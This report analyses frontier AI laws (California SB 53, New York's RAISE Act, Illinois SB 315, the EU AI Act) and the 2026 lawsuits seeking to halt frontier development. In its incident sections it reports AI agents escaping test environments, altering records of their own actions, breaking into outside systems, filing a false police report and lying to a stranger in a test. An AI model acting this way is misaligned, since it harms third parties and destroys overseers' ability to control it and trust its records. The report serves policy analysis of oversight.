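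Some critics think triggers will never be enforced once they are met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the commitments people would have written in 2020 and argues that AI has since met conditions such as deceptive behaviour, without the pause those commitments would have required. This is a fair warning, though hindsight makes it easy to choose triggers that have already been met. People in 2020 might also have set some triggers too low, because they had never seen a model deceive someone in a harmless test. A written trigger at least obliges anyone who wants to ignore it to explain why.

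Research can also take the place of action, as it did with leaded petrol after 1926. A deadline for the research is not enough if nothing happens when it passes, so the legislature should decide in advance what follows if the evidence is still unclear. It could make temporary safeguards permanent unless a study shows that they are unnecessary, or let them expire unless a study shows that they are needed. Permanence is easy to defend as the default for a filter against virus questions, which places little burden on users. A ban on open models would heavily burden many harmless users, so a legislature might reasonably let it expire by default.

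## How AI laws and lawsuits have set the standard

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws on frontier models. Each law imposes duties on developers based on their size or the computing power they use, without first requiring proof that their models are dangerous. The three state laws mostly require documents and give officials no power to block a release. People who want to stop frontier development have instead gone to court, where they must prove far more.

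### From the veto to SB 53

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues published the final version of the study that Newsom ordered after vetoing SB 1047. They took no position on any bill. They wrote that evidence of AI's potential to help with weapons and to escape control had grown since their March draft, but they gave no probability of catastrophe. They treated missing evidence largely as something a law could help supply. Their motto was "trust but verify", meaning that developers may go ahead but must disclose enough for outsiders to check them.

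They recommended publishing safety practices, having outsiders assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harmful incidents. Within about a month, Senator Wiener had rewritten a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the study may have given Wiener the go-ahead. The legislature cited the study in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

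SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Developers must publish their safety plans and report on each new model, but they don't have to use outside assessors, only disclose whether they did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

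Between Newsom's veto and his signing of SB 53, the evidence improved, but the rule also became much less demanding. His signature therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence had reached some threshold. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no ban on risky releases, so a much lower probability of disaster would be enough to justify it. The legislature only partly addressed Newsom's complaint about smaller models. It acknowledged that they might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it might then need to pass another law.

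### What the four laws ask people to prove

New York and Illinois largely copied California's frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one template, including most definitions and thresholds. The European Union regulates "systemic risk" and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
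| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk covered | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | As California | As California | Harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society that can spread at scale; no figures |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | As California | As California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission names |
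| What they must show | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | Much the same, to a new office in the financial services department | Much the same, to the state emergency agency, plus a yearly outside audit | Tests, risk assessments, safeguards and security, documented for the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
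| What officials must prove to punish | The developer failed to publish or report, misled people, or broke its own framework | As California | As California, or it breached the audit duty | It broke the rules intentionally or negligently |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
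| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

(California and Illinois also require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.)

California's definition requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no probability. A developer can reasonably leave a billion-dollar accident out of its framework if it thinks the chance is one in a million, but clearly not if it thinks the chance is one in ten. The legislature left developers, and ultimately the courts, to judge the probabilities in between. The law's threshold for harm is modest by the standards of this debate. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which involved no AI, did about $10 billion of damage by the US government's estimate. Developers can therefore study precedents for some of the harms the law covers, but not for human extinction.

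European law shifts part of the burden of proof to developers. The Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a developer that disagrees must give well-supported reasons. The code of practice, published in July 2025, names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

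American state officials can punish a developer without proving that anything was dangerous. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a trial with 500 novices before each release, but runs one with 40. The attorney general can win by comparing the framework with the developer's record of the trial. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", there would probably be no case. An early analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a developer to promise little, although a vague plan may look bad next to its rivals' plans.

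The fines won't do much to change this. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined at most $1 million for one violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU.

New York's law was originally tougher. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks. This was the only rule in the bill that would have required somebody to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The governor negotiated changes, and the final law does not include it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the largest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

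What remains has broad support. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, provided that developers disclose information useful to whoever writes the next rule.

### Break-ins that nobody had to report

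SB 53 was in force when AI agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, so those incidents are a fair test of it. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

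New York uses nearly the same list, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows.

The break-ins injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three kinds. What OpenAI's agents did might fit the last kind, since they got out of their test environment and some altered the records of their actions. But OpenAI's lawyers could dispute how much that raised the risk of catastrophe. Claude's intrusions probably don't fit, because Anthropic found that Claude had internet access through a misunderstanding, so it did not need to deceive its developer to get out. The last kind also doesn't cover a model that lies to a stranger, as one did in the British institute's test.

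The gap was partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the final bill, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these are much more common than crashes and investigators can learn from them before anyone dies. California's law mostly excludes near misses, although they are the best early evidence about a disaster with no precedent.

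The state has had to get that evidence in other ways. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint's title page cites two much older laws, on unfair competition and nuisance.

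The number alone doesn't show how serious the 80 events were, and "lost control" could cover anything from a stray web request to a break-in. A short report on each event would show how serious it was and cost a company of OpenAI's size very little, so the legislature could widen the definition to any unauthorised access to an outsider's system without needing much more evidence of catastrophe.

The EU has a similar problem. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on the definition of "serious incident". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and hasn't said whether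 it reported the Australian break-in to the AI Office. The institute wants officials to interpret the definition according to its purpose and give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

Another difficulty in Europe is that the AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market. It does apply to testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers can argue about whether an agent that escapes into a real network counts as being tested in real-world conditions. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that a developer uses only internally, which made it more useful for the incidents of 2026.

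### Audits and the power to intervene

Illinois went furthest in checking what developers say. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as a move from disclosure to verification. According to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

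An auditor can find out whether the 500-novice trial took place. That would make the published record more trustworthy, and a legislator considering a stricter rule would need to trust it. But the audit only tests whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a poor framework can pass. Audits also don't start until 2028 and happen once a year, while a leading developer may release several models between audits.

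California has a modest process for updating its AI law. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review new evidence every year and recommend changes to how the law defines the models and developers it covers. The state's emergency office must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of incidents. Neither the review nor the summary automatically triggers a stricter rule, as an if-then commitment would.

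Of the four laws, only the EU's lets regulators pull a model from the market. If an evaluation gives the Commission a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sale of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can act before anyone is hurt. "Serious and substantiated concern" is a standard of proof similar to the one in the Pfizer case, where officials needed scientific support but not conclusive evidence. Courts have not yet decided what makes a concern serious or what substantiates it.

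This power comes too late for some dangers because it applies to models already on the market, and a recall does little about an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Its effectiveness also depends on the quality of the evaluations behind it. Still, the Commission can request documents and access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, so it doesn't have to wait for a whistleblower, though California might.

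### The argument over a national law

The United States still has no federal law of this kind. In June 2025 Republicans in Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. A year later, the proposals were milder. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week, a day after the White House issued an order on advanced AI.

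On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for a stronger federal law, though not a bill. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, lists mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers among them. The principles go beyond the state laws, because a developer could keep every promise in its own framework and still fail a mandatory standard. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), they address other AI harms as well as catastrophes.

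Two days later, Londono (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the state laws. As evidence, Londono cited America's experience with other digital technologies, where a patchwork of state rules proved "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". FREOPP, another free-market think tank, reported that legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills related to AI by March 2026. It expected most of them to hold back American companies in competition with China without making anyone safer.

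The number of bills is poor evidence about frontier rules, because most bills never pass and many concern other subjects, such as chatbots for children or training data. A better measure would be how much more a company that already obeys the first frontier law would have to spend to obey the second and third. That extra cost is probably small today, since a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor would satisfy most of what all three states require. It could grow if the states' rules diverge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that governments still disagree about key definitions, and that such details have obstructed legislation before.

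Frazier and Thierer make another argument for a national law in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, objecting that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the whole country. They have a point, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. An audit required by Illinois in effect applies everywhere, including in Texas, where voters had no say. Supporters of state laws can answer that Congress has always been free to pass a national law and hasn't.

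The states are less useful as laboratories for different approaches than CSIS suggests, because all three laws cover the same few companies. Without a comparison group, researchers will struggle to tell whether a 72-hour reporting deadline works better than a 15-day one. The laws do produce a regular supply of documents and incident reports, which a federal override could end.

Much therefore depends on what a federal law would put in place of the state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow an override only for the specific tasks that Congress takes over, and only if the federal framework is strong. That is sensible, because legislators would lose little evidence if Congress replaced the state laws with an equally good national reporting duty, but a great deal if it overrode them for three years without requiring developers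 to tell the government what they were finding. In that time, at the rate the UN panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow between 35-fold and 512-fold.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that any domestic law can do much about frontier development, as opposed to the uses of AI within a country, because development is a global competition. This objection is stronger against a speed limit than against a reporting duty, because the government can learn from an American company's incident reports regardless of what China does.

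The midterm elections of November 2026 made a federal law more likely. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won back control of Congress while stressing the need to regulate AI. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves.

### The suit to stop frontier development

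On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. That would be far stricter than anything in the four laws, and the plaintiffs carry the burden of proof.

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

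1. letting AI systems improve themselves;
2. developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
3. deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for things like foul smoke that harm a whole community.

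To get an order, the plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, which may be enough, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023. They must then prove, by the ordinary civil standard of proof, that a practice is unlawful or unfair and is likely to continue. If they want the companies to stop before a trial, the judge will also consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime.

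The hacking claim has the strongest factual support. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian portal, as well as an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote counts. But computer-crime laws generally punish people who break in knowingly, and the companies will say that none of their staff meant to. No statute forbids building AI that improves itself, so the plaintiffs' claim against that practice has to rely on the broader ideas of nuisance and unfairness. Under one test of unfairness, California judges weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, which is much the same comparison a legislator would have to make.

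The plaintiffs' proposed remedy, a freeze on all new models, is even harder to justify, because judges normally tailor an order to the wrong it addresses. Proof that agents escaped from badly isolated tests would support an order to isolate the tests properly. For a freeze, the plaintiffs must prove that nothing milder would work, and their best evidence of that is statements by company leaders.

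### Warnings as evidence

The coalition quotes the defendants' leaders at length. Amodei puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

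Courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, even when they would exclude similar remarks by outsiders. Such statements make it hard for the company to claim that it never considered the danger, but they are weaker evidence that the danger is real. A chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe has the same weaknesses as any other forecast of one.

The statements also differ a good deal. Altman's blog post dates from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, so the company can argue that he wasn't speaking for it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta raised concerns about misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and about keeping superintelligence under human control, but in the quoted passage he doesn't say how likely any of these dangers is. Anthropic's warning is stronger evidence. Two days before the suit, the company told prospective investors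 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so lawyers check such passages carefully. But they also have every reason to list each conceivable risk, and the warning concerns how large the harm could be, not how likely it is.

Whether Amodei's figure of 25% would be enough depends on what the plaintiffs have to prove. It would be too low if they had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. But if the judge believed the figure, it would be ample to show that the companies are more likely than not creating an unreasonable risk. Judge Wright resolved a similar ambiguity for leaded petrol by treating severity as part of danger, but Wright was interpreting a statute in which Congress had used the word "endanger", and the San Francisco judge has no such statute on AI.

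The companies can also point to SB 53, in which the legislature considered catastrophic risk, required disclosure and chose not to ban anything. The suit could still succeed, because conduct can be unfair even if no law forbids it. But a judge may well think that elected politicians should decide whether to halt an industry.

If leaders learn that their candid warnings can be used as evidence in lawsuits, they may stop giving them. Legislators would then lose a source of evidence, though not a very precise one. But if a suit survives the early motions, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Unless the parties settle or the court seals the papers, the documents and testimony could reveal more than SB 53 has, even if the judge never orders a freeze.

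### Narrower orders

Several states have asked for less. In September, for example, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in November. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

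Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the suits were coordinated and share long identical passages. Most of the allegations concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including teenagers, and here the states can point to actual victims. But the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. An order in those words would put the burden of proof on the developer, as approval before sale does, even though no legislature had voted for it. It would also leave the standard of proof to the judge, and a judge who took "ensure" to mean certainty would in effect ban such models.
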